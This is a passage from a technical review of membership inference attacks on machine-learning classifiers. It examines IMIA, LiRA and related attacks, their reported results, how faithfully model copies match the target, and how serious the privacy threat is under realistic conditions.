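Var(z) = E[Var(z | o)] + Var(E[z | o]).

The last term cannot be negative, so E[Var(z | o)] ≤ Var(z). On average, scores vary no more among models that would have given the target's answers than among all models. They therefore expected an attack that uses the answers properly to succeed more often.

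The inequality is correct, but it is of little use for predicting how any one attack will do, because it holds only on average over possible targets. If the variance is 2 among all models, the variance among models that agree with the target could be 0.5 for nine targets in ten and 6 for the tenth, and the average of 1.05 would still satisfy the inequality. The inequality also describes models that happen to agree with the target, while imitative training pushes a model towards agreement, which may not produce the same spread of scores.

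Lower variance does not guarantee better separation of members from non-members either. Suppose the in-models' and out-models' averages are 4 apart, with a standard deviation of 2. If imitation halves the standard deviation but brings the averages to 1 apart, the gap shrinks from two standard deviations to one. The averages could move closer like this if the target's answers carry a member's influence into the out-models.

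A simpler argument is that more information can never weaken the best possible attack, since the attacker can ignore it. But IMIA may not use the information well. The published version omits the inequality and relies on experiments.

### Results

For the two CIFAR datasets, Du and colleagues trained the target on 10,000 images and tested on those members plus 10,000 non-members. The preprint names ResNet50 as the main architecture. The published paper gives the same figures but names a WideResNet-28 for CIFAR and a ResNet-18 for the two simpler datasets. For the shopping and hospital data, Purchase-100 and Texas-100, the target was a plain neural network.

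The table shows the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%. IMIA used ten pairs of models in the non-adaptive tests and ten models per record set in the adaptive tests. The other attacks used 256 shadow models.

| Data | LiRA, non-adaptive | PMIA, non-adaptive | IMIA, non-adaptive | LiRA, adaptive | IMIA, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.34% | 0.77% | 1.86% | 2.01% | 2.35% |
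| Fashion-MNIST | 1.00% | 3.51% | 5.08% | 6.03% | 7.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.94% | 1.84% | 3.42% | 2.60% | 3.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.71% | 5.01% | 7.32% | 18.03% | 19.82% |
| Purchase-100 | 0.06% | 2.28% | 9.54% | 11.33% | 16.57% |
| Texas-100 | 0.17% | 5.72% | 10.61% | 24.24% | 24.88% |

On CIFAR-10, the non-adaptive IMIA found 342 members and PMIA found 184. IMIA also ranked first in all 16 combinations of the four image datasets and four architectures. Its lead over PMIA was sometimes modest. With DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100, for example, IMIA found 21.56% of members and PMIA found 18.78%.

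On CIFAR-10, IMIA's balanced accuracy was 61.08%, only slightly above PMIA's 60.05% and the 59.97% reached by a plain threshold on the target's loss, which needs no local models. But the plain threshold found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so using local models helps only with the attacker's most confident claims of membership.

None of these comparisons removes only the in-models from IMIA. The closest is between GLiRA, which has only distilled out-models, and an IMIA variant that kept the in-models but used ordinary distillation for the out-models. On CIFAR-10, the variant found 2.46% of members and GLiRA found 0.90%. The two also differ in their scoring rules and numbers of models, so comparing PMIA with LiRA is the cleaner test of what the member side contributes.

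#### The adaptive results

IMIA's advantage over LiRA shrinks when LiRA has real in-models. IMIA then found 10% more members on CIFAR-100 and 3% more on Texas-100, though it still found 39% more on CIFAR-10 and 46% more on Purchase-100.

Moving to the adaptive setting barely helped IMIA on CIFAR-10 but raised its true positive rate on CIFAR-100 from 7.32% to 19.82%. This may be because pivots are poor stand-ins for members when there are 100 classes. But the adaptive attacker also trains on the whole pool of suspected records, which includes the target's entire training set, so better in-models may not be the only reason for the gain.

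The other half of *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* describes another way to make shadow models resemble the target in the adaptive setting. The attacker runs LiRA once and picks out the records whose membership seems nearly certain. The attacker then trains new shadow models, each on data that includes all the apparent members and none of the apparent non-members, and repeats the process. In a test on CIFAR-100 with a larger pool of records, this raised LiRA's true positive rate from 37.62% to 45.37% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

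Du and colleagues applied the same cascade to both attacks. On CIFAR-10, after nine rounds, LiRA found 2.53% of members without a false positive, up from 1.30%, and IMIA went from 2.33% to 2.60%. The two different ways of adapting local models to the target ended at nearly the same level, but LiRA needed 1,281 hours of computing and IMIA about 60.

#### The tabular results

In the table, IMIA's largest relative gain over PMIA was more than fourfold, on Purchase-100. Du and colleagues write that every attack did worse on the two tabular datasets than on CIFAR-100, because the tabular models overfit less. Their figures contradict this, since the non-adaptive IMIA found 9.54% and 10.61% of members on the tabular datasets and 7.32% on CIFAR-100.

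The adaptive comparison on these data may also be uneven. The LiRA results match those in the earlier PMIA paper to the last digit, even though the earlier target models were reportedly trained on about 80,000 shopping records and the later ones on 32,887. If the LiRA figures come from the earlier models, IMIA had the easier task, because models usually overfit more on smaller training sets.

### Where the time saving comes from

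On CIFAR-10, the non-adaptive IMIA took 6.7 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and PMIA took 143 hours. A pair of imitative models takes about 40 minutes to train, longer than the roughly 33 minutes for a single shadow model, so the time saved comes entirely from training fewer models.

PMIA's 256 shadow models, however, can be reused against any target with the same design and kind of training data, while IMIA's models must be trained again for each target. On these figures, PMIA would require less training in total for someone who attacks or audits 22 or more similar models.

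The comparison also sets IMIA against versions of its rivals that use a lot of compute. PMIA's developers tested it with 32 to 256 shadow models and described it as "quite robust". With 32 models it should take about 18 hours. RMIA, which compares the suspected record with many randomly chosen ones, was designed to use little compute. According to Jebreel and colleagues, it can match LiRA's usual performance with one to four local models, but Du and colleagues gave it 128.

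IMIA still appears more efficient when the attacks are given equal computing time. Du and colleagues compared them on MNIST at computing times equivalent to between one and 256 shadow models, and IMIA did best throughout. When computing time was plentiful, fitting bell curves to the imitative models' scores worked better than the simple difference of squares.

The hours do not account for queries to the target. An attacker using IMIA must send the auxiliary records to the target before testing anything, which ordinary shadow training does not require. A service that charges for queries or limits them would reduce IMIA's advantage.

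### Can these tests measure a false positive rate of 0.001%?

The preprint also reports true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.001%. A test needs 100,000 non-members to allow one false positive at that rate, but the largest test, on Purchase-100, had only 32,887. The published version gives the same numbers for a false positive rate of 0%.

In the CIFAR tests, the threshold sits just above the highest-scoring of 10,000 non-members, so a new non-member has about one chance in 10,001 of scoring higher. An attacker should therefore expect a false positive rate of about 0.01% in later use. This rate differs from both labels and is ten times the preprint's figure.

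The most striking claim for IMIA is that it found about ten times as many members as PMIA on Fashion-MNIST, 2.52% compared with 0.25%, or roughly 294 and 29 of 11,667 members. Both rates depend on a single high-scoring non-member in each run. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, which allows 11 mistakes, IMIA's advantage was 45%.

Averaging over ten runs makes the results steadier, but it still doesn't give a real measurement at a false positive rate of 0.001%. On MNIST, IMIA's true positive rate over the ten runs was 1.86% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. That is 217 members, give or take 7. Chance alone would usually make such a count vary by about 15, so the runs may not have been fully independent. Even so, PMIA's rate was enough lower, at 0.77% with a standard deviation of 0.18 points, to make the difference convincing.

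### Why did the older distillation attacks do so badly?

Du and colleagues also reran three attacks that use distilled models and found far fewer members than in earlier tests. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with CIFAR-10 first and CIFAR-100 second. The earlier figures for LiRA and GLiRA come from Galichin and colleagues, and those for SeqMIA and Attack D come from the SeqMIA paper.

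| Non-adaptive attack | Earlier test | Rerun, ResNet | Rerun, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 2.30%, 9.13% (ResNet-34) | 0.94%, 2.71% | 2.33%, 6.77% |
| GLiRA, KL loss | 5.29%, 14.49% (ResNet-34) | 0.90%, 3.88% | 2.50%, 5.71% |
| SeqMIA | 11.99%, 37.03% (VGG-16) | 0.51%, 3.21% | 1.83%, 4.78% |
| Attack D | 0.77%, 1.21% (VGG-16) | 0.00%, 0.00% | 0.00%, 0.00% |

Attack D's zeros probably result from the way the rerun scored records. The score was the share of 256 distilled models on which the record had a higher loss than on the target, so it could take only 257 values. If non-members' losses on the target are distributed much like their losses on the distilled models, the target's loss will be the lowest for about one non-member in 257. Among 10,000 non-members, about 39 would then share the top score with the most exposed members. A threshold has to accept all 39 or none, and a false positive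 rate of 0.1% allows only ten, so the attack flags no records at that rate.

Ye and colleagues had avoided this problem by smoothing between the measured losses. They reported results at much higher false positive rates, so the rerun does not contradict them. In the rerun, the attack still picked up a strong signal, with a balanced accuracy of 76.60% on CIFAR-100.

Attack R, which uses ordinary out-models, also scored zero throughout the rerun, but not in other tests. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports that Attack R found 0.23% of members on CIFAR-10 and 0.52% on CIFAR-100 at an even stricter false positive rate of 0.01%.

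For SeqMIA, the most likely reason is the difference between the target models. Both tests used a VGG-16, but the SeqMIA paper's model classified 29.6% of new CIFAR-100 pictures correctly, and the rerun's classified 72.3%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that LiRA's success is closely related to how much higher a model's loss is on test data than on training data. Other attacks that rely on loss probably benefit from the same difference.

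GLiRA's results are harder to explain. LiRA also did worse in the rerun with a ResNet, which again suggests that the target was less vulnerable, but GLiRA lost much of its advantage over LiRA. On CIFAR-100, GLiRA found fewer members than LiRA for each of the other three architectures. With MobileNetV2, for example, GLiRA found 7.06% of members and LiRA found 15.34%. LiRA used 256 models in the rerun and GLiRA used 128, whereas Galichin and colleagues had used 128 for both. Each distilled model was also trained on half as much data as in the original test, which may have made it a worse copy of the target.

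Du and colleagues reran the older attacks with their default settings, which they acknowledge may not suit every data set, but tried several settings for IMIA. Even PMIA, from much the same team, found fewer members on the two CIFAR collections in the rerun than in its own paper, with the same numbers of records. Its original 11.5% on CIFAR-100 is higher than the 7.32% reported for IMIA. The ranking therefore holds for these targets and settings, and comparing figures from separate papers cannot establish which attack is best.

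### Later work

All the IMIA results discussed here come from its developers. They have published their code, so other researchers can check whether IMIA still outperforms other attacks on different targets and when those attacks are better tuned.

Papers from 2026 still measure progress against LiRA. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) calls it the main benchmark for modern attacks. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) presents RMIA and GLiRA as attempts to reduce the computation LiRA needs, and notes that training the local models is still the most computationally demanding part of GLiRA.

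BaVarIA, a newer attack from *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, saves computing without imitating the target. It uses ordinary shadow models but makes LiRA's estimates of each record's variance more stable by combining them with a prior expectation, and it improves on LiRA in the non-adaptive setting. Comparing BaVarIA with IMIA at equal computing time would help show how much of IMIA's efficiency comes from imitation and how much from no longer estimating variances from too few models.

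## Does a more faithful copy make a stronger attack?

Whether a more faithful copy helps depends on how the attacker uses it and on which records it matches the target. Du and colleagues attribute IMIA's success to local models that behave more like the target than shadow models do. A perfect copy would suit an attacker who uses it as a stand-in for the target, but it would reveal nothing to one who compares the two models' scores, because every record would score the same on both.

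### Ways to measure fidelity

The simplest measure of a copy's fidelity is label agreement, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the target choose the same class. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) uses this measure and lists membership inference among the attacks that benefit from a high-fidelity copy.

High agreement doesn't require any copying. Two models that each classify 95% of pictures correctly must agree on at least 90% of them, even if they have nothing to do with each other. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) therefore looks separately at the inputs that the target gets wrong. The share of the target's mistakes that the copy repeats is

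(agreement − share that both classify correctly) / (1 − target's accuracy).

The study found that copies differ from the target mainly on inputs the target gets wrong, so a more accurate target is easier to copy with high agreement. For example, suppose the target is right on 90% of inputs, the copy agrees with it on 92%, and both are right on 88%. The copy then repeats 98% of the target's correct answers but only 40% of its mistakes.

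Label agreement also changes little when the copy is made with the target's own training data, though this matters most in membership inference. In *MExMI*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues trained a target on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and copied it using three pools of pictures. Agreement was 90.3% when the pool contained none of the target's training pictures, 91.3% when half the pool came from the training set, and 92.3% when the pool was the training set itself.

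A second measure is the distance between the two models' outputs, such as the KL divergence between probabilities or the squared error between logits. It detects differences in confidence that can't be seen by comparing labels. If the target gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 and the copy gives it 0.70, both predict the same label, but their log-odds for that class are 3.89 and 0.85.

The third measure applies to a set of copies and asks whether the target's score falls where they predict. Du and colleagues fit a bell curve to the copies' scores for a record, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and compute the normalized residual of the target's score s:

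r = (s − μ) / σ.

If the copies predict well, the residuals for many records should follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This tests whether the copies' spread matches how widely the target's scores vary around the copies' average, so copies that vary widely can still pass.

All three measures depend on which records are used in the test. An attacker can hold back some auxiliary records and measure fidelity on those, but they are all non-members. The attacker can't measure fidelity on members without knowing which records are members. Two copies could match the target equally well on non-members even if only one of them had learned the target's extra confidence on members from its answers to other queries.

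*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) gives an example of average fidelity hiding such a difference. Letting the copy also learn from unlabelled inputs generally raised its agreement with the target when queries were limited, but lowered agreement on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. According to the study, this happens because the technique keeps the copy from learning the sharply curved parts of the target's decision boundary. An otherwise good copy could miss the effect of a memorised outlier in the same way, because that effect may be limited to a small region.

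### An illustration with bell curves

The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker uses a copy as a baseline and subtracts its score for each record from the target's. For non-members, the differences follow a bell curve centred on 0. For members they centre on 2, because training raised the target's confidence. Both curves have the same standard deviation, the spread. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold lies 3.09 spreads above 0, so

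TPR = 1 − Φ(3.09 − gap/spread),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The best balanced accuracy is Φ(gap / (2 × spread)).

| Copy used as a baseline | Gap | Spread | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less faithful | 2 | 1.5 | 4% | 75% |
| More faithful on non-members | 2 | 1.0 | 14% | 84% |
| Equally faithful on non-members, but absorbs half the gap | 1 | 1.0 | 2% | 69% |

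When the copy predicts non-members' scores more precisely, the true positive rate more than triples, while balanced accuracy rises by nine points. But if the copy also reproduces half of the target's extra confidence in members, the attack becomes weaker than it was with the less faithful copy. The attack's strength depends only on the ratio of gap to spread. The spread fell by a third here, so the more faithful copy makes a stronger attack only if it reproduces less than a third of the gap.

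Training more shadow models cannot narrow the spread in the same way. Suppose models trained without a record have scores that vary around a common average with variance σ², and the target is one of them. The difference between its score and the average of N shadow models has variance

σ² (1 + 1/N).

The 1/N term comes from chance differences among the shadow models and shrinks as the attacker trains more of them. The rest comes from the target's chance deviation and stays the same however many shadow models there are, so going from 10 to 256 narrows the spread by less than 5%. A copy can do better because the target's answers to other queries may reveal part of its deviation.

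The next table keeps the spread at 1.0 and varies how much of the gap reaches the copy.

| Share of the gap that the copy absorbs | TPR with the copy as a baseline | TPR with the copy as a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| A quarter | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Half | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| All | 0.1% | 13.8% |

Unlike a baseline, a stand-in should therefore copy the target's behaviour on members. Real stand-ins would do worse than the table suggests, because their scores also vary with the difficulty of each record.

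### Do imitative models predict the target's scores better?

Du and colleagues trained 256 shadow models and 256 imitative models in the adaptive setting. On all six data sets, the imitative models' residuals were closer to a standard bell curve.

The shadow models' residuals were far from one, which is slightly surprising because a target trained the same way is in effect one more shadow model. Its scores should fall within the shadow models' range about as often as the shadow models' own scores do. This particular target may have been more or less confident than average on many records at once, which imitation can correct. Another possible reason, unrelated to the target, is that a bell curve fits the shadow models' scores badly.

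They also measured the height of each bell curve at the target's actual score. A greater height means that score is more likely under the curve. The table gives the average height for imitative models divided by the average for shadow models. The last two columns give the Wasserstein distance between the scores of in-models and out-models, which is the average distance one set of scores must move to match the other.

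| Data | Height ratio, members | Height ratio, non-members | In–out distance, shadow models | In–out distance, imitative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.18 | 1.52 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.31 | 1.60 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.52 | 1.92 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Purchase-100 | 1.64 | 1.97 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Texas-100 | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

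The height ratios are the best direct evidence that imitation increases fidelity. If every curve had the correct width, and the width were the same for all records, the ratio would equal the shadow models' spread divided by the imitative models' spread. By that rough guide, the ratio of 1.60 for CIFAR-10 non-members would mean that the imitative models' spread is about 38% narrower, slightly more than the 33% reduction in the illustration, from 1.5 to 1.0.

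The improvement was smaller for members on every data set. This is plausible because the last stage of training an in-model uses true labels instead of the target's outputs. Neither ratio measures how much of the members' influence the out-models absorb. For that, Du and colleagues would have had to compare the out-models' scores for a record when the target had trained on it and when it had not.

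The Wasserstein distances compare the local models only with each other, so they don't measure how faithfully those models copy the target. For two bell curves of equal width, the distance is the gap between their averages, however wide the curves are. Du and colleagues take the imitative models' larger distances as a sign that these models better capture how the target treats members and non-members. But shadow models trained like the target should show roughly the same gap as the target. On CIFAR-10 the imitative models' gap was nearly eight times the shadow models' gap, so the extra training on the in-models' records may have exaggerated it. An exaggerated gap might still help to rank records.

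### Changing how the models imitate

In their ablation tests, Du and colleagues changed one part of IMIA at a time. The table shows non-adaptive true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| How the local models learn | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow training on true labels | 0.69% | 1.46% |
| Imitation of the target's labels only | 1.43% | 2.03% |
| Ordinary distillation with the KL loss | 1.09% | 2.46% |
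| Imitation loss with equal weights for all classes | 1.44% | 3.14% |
| Imitation loss with the standard weights | 1.86% | 3.42% |
| Imitation loss with much heavier weights on the two main classes | 1.75% | 3.29% |

With the same scoring rule and number of models, replacing shadow training with imitation more than doubled the share of CIFAR-10 members found in the adaptive setting, from 1.78% to 3.61%. Balanced accuracy in the non-adaptive test rose only from 59.57% to 61.08%, so the benefit appeared mainly at low false positive rates, as in the illustration.

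These versions differ almost only in fidelity, but Du and colleagues did not measure each one's fidelity. More information from the target did not always produce a stronger attack. On MNIST, imitating only the target's labels worked better than ordinary distillation, which uses the target's probabilities.

On CIFAR-10, about 70% of the improvement over ordinary distillation came from replacing the KL loss with a squared error on log probabilities. The rest came from giving more weight to the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class, the two classes that determine the confidence score. On MNIST, this weighting contributed slightly more than half of the improvement. The weighting puts less emphasis on matching the other classes, so a copy can be less faithful overall and still more useful to the attacker.

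Matching only the target's loss on each record was much less effective, with a true positive rate of 1.24% on CIFAR-10. But this version also used the loss to score records, so lower fidelity may not explain the whole drop.

Du and colleagues also varied how long the in-models train on true labels after the imitation stage. They suggest that too much of this training makes the models forget the target. On CIFAR-10, the non-adaptive attack found 3.42% of members after 20 passes, 3.22% after 50 and 3.34% after 100. The adaptive attack found 3.61%, 3.69% and 3.68%. Forgetting the target should weaken both attacks, but the adaptive attack did not get worse, so the small drop in the non-adaptive attack is weak evidence for this explanation. After only 10 passes, the adaptive attack found just 2.35%, probably because the in-models had not yet learned their records well.

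The choice of pivots mattered little. On MNIST, the true positive rate was 1.86% with the 100 pivots per class that had the lowest loss on the target model, and 1.79% with 100 per class picked at random.

Galichin and colleagues varied the amount of imitation more gradually. Their local models minimise

α × (distance from the target's outputs) + (1 − α) × (loss on the true labels).

At α = 0 this is ordinary shadow training, and at α = 1 the models ignore the true labels. They tried values of α in steps of 0.1 against a MobileNet-V2 trained on CIFAR-10. The attack found more members at a false positive rate of 0.01% as α increased, whether or not the local models had the target's architecture, so they chose α = 1. This is the closest test of whether more imitation makes a better baseline, but it covered only one kind of target, at a false positive rate that allows one mistake per 10,000 non-members,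 and they did not report fidelity for each α.

Their comparison of losses shows that the answer can also depend on how one scores the attack. Against a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the attack using squared error on the logits found more members than the one using the KL loss at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but fewer at 1% (12.19% against 15.06%). Its AUC was 0.534, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.694 for KL.

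### Other architectures, more data and different data

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture will usually build a less faithful copy. Galichin and colleagues attacked ResNet-34 targets with VGG16 local models. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the brackets show the relative change compared with ResNet-34 local models.

| Attack with VGG16 local models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
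|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive LiRA | 3.18% (+38%) | 6.62% (−27%) | 3.89% (+22%) |
| GLiRA, KL loss | 4.01% (−24%) | 10.54% (−27%) | 5.91% (−13%) |
| GLiRA, squared error | 4.66% (−24%) | 14.65% (−17%) | 4.93% (−2%) |

GLiRA with the wrong architecture still found more members than LiRA with the right one on all three data sets. But both versions of GLiRA found fewer members with the wrong architecture than with the right one on every data set, while LiRA found more on two. Galichin and colleagues write that distillation helps especially when the architecture is unknown. For the squared-error version, this was true only on CIFAR-100, where it found 1.9 times as many members as LiRA with the right architecture and 2.2 times as many with the wrong one. On the other two data sets, its lead over LiRA shrank.

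Du and colleagues report that IMIA performed only slightly worse on CIFAR-100 when its substitute models had a different architecture from the target. They attribute this to imitation, which pushes models of different designs towards similar predictions. Neither team's test changes fidelity alone, because changing the architecture also changes how the models overfit and may change how much they vary between training runs.

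More auxiliary data helps up to a point. Galichin and colleagues trained targets on 50,000 CINIC-10 pictures and gave each local model 25,000, 50,000 or 75,000. Both GLiRA and LiRA improved when the number rose from 25,000 to 50,000. At 75,000, GLiRA stayed about the same and LiRA got worse. Their explanation is that shadow models trained on more data than the target generalize better than it does, and so resemble it less. GLiRA avoids this problem because its models learn to imitate the target's answers instead of predicting the true labels.

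Both teams also tested auxiliary data from a different source, training the target on CIFAR-10 pictures and the local models on ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. Both attacks became weaker. IMIA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% dropped most noticeably, while its balanced accuracy remained fairly high. Galichin and colleagues suggest that the copies learn how the target responds to ImageNet pictures, which differs from how it responds to CIFAR-10 pictures. In IMIA, the different source also makes the pivots poorer substitutes for real members, so lower fidelity may not explain the whole drop.

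### Evidence from model extraction

Researchers who study model extraction routinely measure fidelity, and some also run membership attacks on their copies. *LoMime* has the clearest comparison for copies used as stand-ins. Its target models return only labels and classify nearly all their training records correctly. The attacker trains copies with three query budgets and measures how often their labels match the target's on separate data.

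| Data | Queries | Label agreement | Attack accuracy on the copy | AUC on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1,000 | 47.4% | 59.7% | 0.590 |
| Location | 10,000 | 76.9% | 78.3% | 0.836 |
| Location | 100,000 | 91.3% | 88.3% | 0.896 |
| Purchase-100 | 10,000 | 59.2% | 56.3% | 0.566 |
| Purchase-100 | 100,000 | 72.7% | 68.0% | 0.715 |
| Purchase-100 | 1,000,000 | 96.2% | 85.0% | 0.865 |
| Texas-100 | 10,000 | 54.8% | 52.9% | 0.521 |
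| Texas-100 | 100,000 | 78.0% | 70.9% | 0.716 |
| Texas-100 | 1,000,000 | 88.6% | 76.6% | 0.811 |

Attacks on the targets had AUCs of 0.892, 0.873 and 0.842. On all three data sets, the attack on the copy became stronger as agreement rose. With the largest budget, it was about as strong as the attack on the target for the location and shopping data. On the hospital data, its accuracy was 4.4 points lower, although the paper's summary reports that the copies were within one point of their targets. This gap persisted at low false positive rates, despite the high agreement.

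For the Purchase-100 copy built from 100,000 queries, the paper's text gives the results that its table lists for a million queries. It then concludes that 100,000 queries recover most of the leakage, which the figures in the table contradict.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fidelity, because the more faithful copies were also made with more queries and were more accurate. Much of the signal may come from copying the target's mistakes. Based on the targets' test accuracies, the correctness baseline, which sends each record to the target once, would be about 70% accurate on Location, 67% on Purchase-100 and 74% on Texas-100. On Purchase-100 and Texas-100, attacks using the copies made with the middle query budget did about as well as this baseline or worse.

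Comparing copies of different targets is also misleading. *LoMime* includes a location model trained with heavy dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The copy of this model agreed with its target slightly more often than the copy of the ordinary model did (92.7% against 91.3%), but its attack AUC was lower (0.842 against 0.896) because the dropout model itself leaked less.

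*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) kept the number of queries fixed and changed how the attacker chose them. Its method selects inputs about which the current copy is uncertain, keeps a varied subset, and favours those close to earlier inputs on which the copy and the target disagreed. The copies had a KL divergence from the target at most half that of copies built with other selection methods.

The more faithful copies did not always give better membership results. When the target was a logistic regression trained on MNIST and the queries were handwritten letters, the attack correctly classified 84.5% of records using the Marich copy and at most 78.0% using the others. But when the target was a neural network also trained on MNIST, the attack's accuracy was 90.6% on the Marich copy, 90.7% on a copy built from random queries, and 90.0% on the target itself.

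But these scores are poor evidence about membership, because the non-members came from a different data set. An attack could succeed by telling digits from letters, which may be why the copies appeared to leak more than their target. The high share of members also inflated the accuracies. For one copy of a CIFAR-10 model, the attack correctly classified 99.3% of members and 10.5% of non-members, for an overall accuracy of 90.4%. Those figures imply that nine records in ten were members, so labelling every record a member would have scored 90%. The balanced accuracy was about 55%, compared with roughly 50% for the less faithful copies.

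Xiao and colleagues plot attack accuracy against a score for the quality of a shadow model, but the score isn't a measure of fidelity to the target's outputs. It combines the shadow model's training loss with the size of its training set n:

Q = −log₁₀(training loss) × n^0.05.

With 2,000 training records, a loss of 0.0001 gives a Q of about 5.8. The attack became more accurate as Q rose, and above 6 it was nearly as accurate as an attack whose shadow model had the target's own training set. The size of the training set barely affects Q, so the result mostly means that the shadow model should fit its training records very closely, as the target does. This supports the idea that a model used to produce labelled examples must respond to its training records much as the target responds to its own. But the attacker's pool contained the target's training pictures, and its other pictures came from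 a different collection, so the test was easier than a normal attack.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies plots attack strength against measured fidelity while keeping everything else the same. Such an experiment would need to measure separately how faithfully the substitute model copies the target on non-members and how much of the members' influence it absorbs.

1. Train many targets with the same architecture, each on a random half of a common pool, so that every record is a member for about half of them.
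2. Build a set of copies of each target from separate auxiliary data. Vary α from 0 to 1, as Galichin and colleagues did, and keep the architecture, queries, training time and number of copies fixed.
3. Measure the distance between the copies' outputs and the target's on fresh non-members.
4. For each record in the pool, compare copies of the targets that trained on it with copies of those that did not. Divide this difference by the same difference between the targets to get the share that the copies absorb. In the toy classifier with the mislabelled record, it was 0.31 out of 0.60, or about half.
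5. Use the same copies as stand-ins, as sources of labelled examples and as baselines, and plot each attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate against both measurements.

If the bell-curve model is right, baselines should improve as the output distance falls, until growing absorption cancels the benefit. Stand-ins should keep improving as absorption grows. Jagielski and colleagues have already trained teachers with and without particular records and distilled students from those teachers, so models like theirs could provide the measurement in step 4.

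## How serious is the threat in practice, and what weakens it?

In most of the tests described so far, half of the records were members. Members are usually much rarer in the lists of patients or customers an attacker would work through, so most of the records the attack labels as members may not be members, even though the attack itself is no worse.

### When members are rare

The odds that a flagged record is a member equal the prior odds times TPR/FPR. The non-adaptive IMIA by Du and colleagues had a TPR of 3.42% at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, so it multiplies the odds by 34.2. If one tested record in a hundred is a member, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 34.2 to 99, and a flagged record has about a 26% chance of being a member.

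| Share of members among tested records | Precision at 3.42% TPR and 0.1% FPR | Precision at 1.45% TPR and 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 79% | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 13% |

The last column uses IMIA's strictest threshold, which an attacker should expect to give an FPR of about 0.01% in later use. Precision improves, but the attack finds fewer than half as many members.

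The right starting chance that someone is in the training data depends on what the attacker already knows. If a hospital trained a model on half of its patients, and the attacker knows that someone was a patient there, a 50% starting chance is realistic. For a name picked from a telephone directory, the chance would be tiny.

The non-members in the tests also differ from those in real attacks. In the membership game, they come from the same distribution as the members, so for the dosing model they would all have the disease too. An attacker who wants to find out whether someone has the disease must also run the attack on healthy people's records, which may produce more or fewer false accusations than the tests suggest.

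### Data and queries outside the laboratory

An attacker needs auxiliary records to train a substitute model. For IMIA on CIFAR-10, the attacker had at least as many images as the target model was trained on. Few strangers could collect thousands of medical records similar to the training data, but another hospital or an insurer might already have them.

Public collections are a possible alternative. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) attacked two published chest X-ray models, one trained on pictures from Stanford Hospital and the other on those from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They used RMIA, which needs few local models, and instead of training one, they downloaded a model that someone else had trained on a third collection. With 25,000 pictures from each hospital, the attacks had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65.

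In each test, all the members came from one hospital and all the non-members from the other. The attack may therefore have partly detected differences between the hospitals' images instead of individual training records. Knolle and colleagues warn that the figures are not comparable with those from standard tests, but they argue that real attackers would face similar differences. Both GLiRA and IMIA also became weaker when the attacker trained substitutes on data from another source.

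Queries are cheap by comparison. In the IMIA tests, the attacker had at most 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. At the price Choquette-Choo and colleagues assumed, about $0.25 for 2,500 queries, sending each picture once would cost $4. The cost would rise if the attacker trained the local models on randomly altered pictures and queried the target with every altered version. Ten models making 20 passes over 10,000 pictures would then need 2 million queries, or about $200.

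### The case that the threat is weak

In their critical review of March 2026, Jebreel and colleagues argue that membership inference is a weak threat to classifiers under realistic conditions. They set five criteria that a serious attack must meet at the same time, and applied them to 13 influential black-box attacks. They counted each attack once per data set, for a total of 61 cases.

| Condition | How the review tests it | Result |
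|---|---|---|
| Membership can reveal sensitive facts | The training set covers a whole population, nobody else shares the person's known details but has a different secret, and the attacker's prior knowledge is plausible | No data set covered its whole population |
| The target is not overfitted | Generalization gap of at most 10 points | 10 of 37 cases with enough information |
| The target is good enough to use | Accuracy within 5% of the best published model | 12 of 50 cases with enough information |
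| The attack is reliable | Precision of at least 95% when one record in ten is a member | 16 of 61 cases |
| The attack is affordable | Mainly, no more than one extra model to train | 5 of 13 attacks |

No case met the last four conditions together. Two attacks on MNIST came close, but one needed 50 extra models and the other, difficulty calibration with one out-model, was not precise enough. On CIFAR-100, the loss-trajectory attack, which uses distilled models, had a precision of 98.65% in a balanced test but 89.02% when one record in ten was a member.

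The review does not cover GLiRA or IMIA, but its rules are easy to apply to IMIA's CIFAR-10 test. The target model passes on overfitting, with a gap of 9.3 points, but fails on accuracy because its 90.4% is too far below the best published result of 99.5%. The attack's precision is 79% or 94%, depending on the threshold, so it narrowly fails at best. The attack also fails on computing effort because it trains ten pairs of models, although this takes less than seven hours on one processor. The rule for computing effort compares the attacker's effort with the owner's, so it is a poor guide to whether a determined attacker has the resources to carry out the attack.

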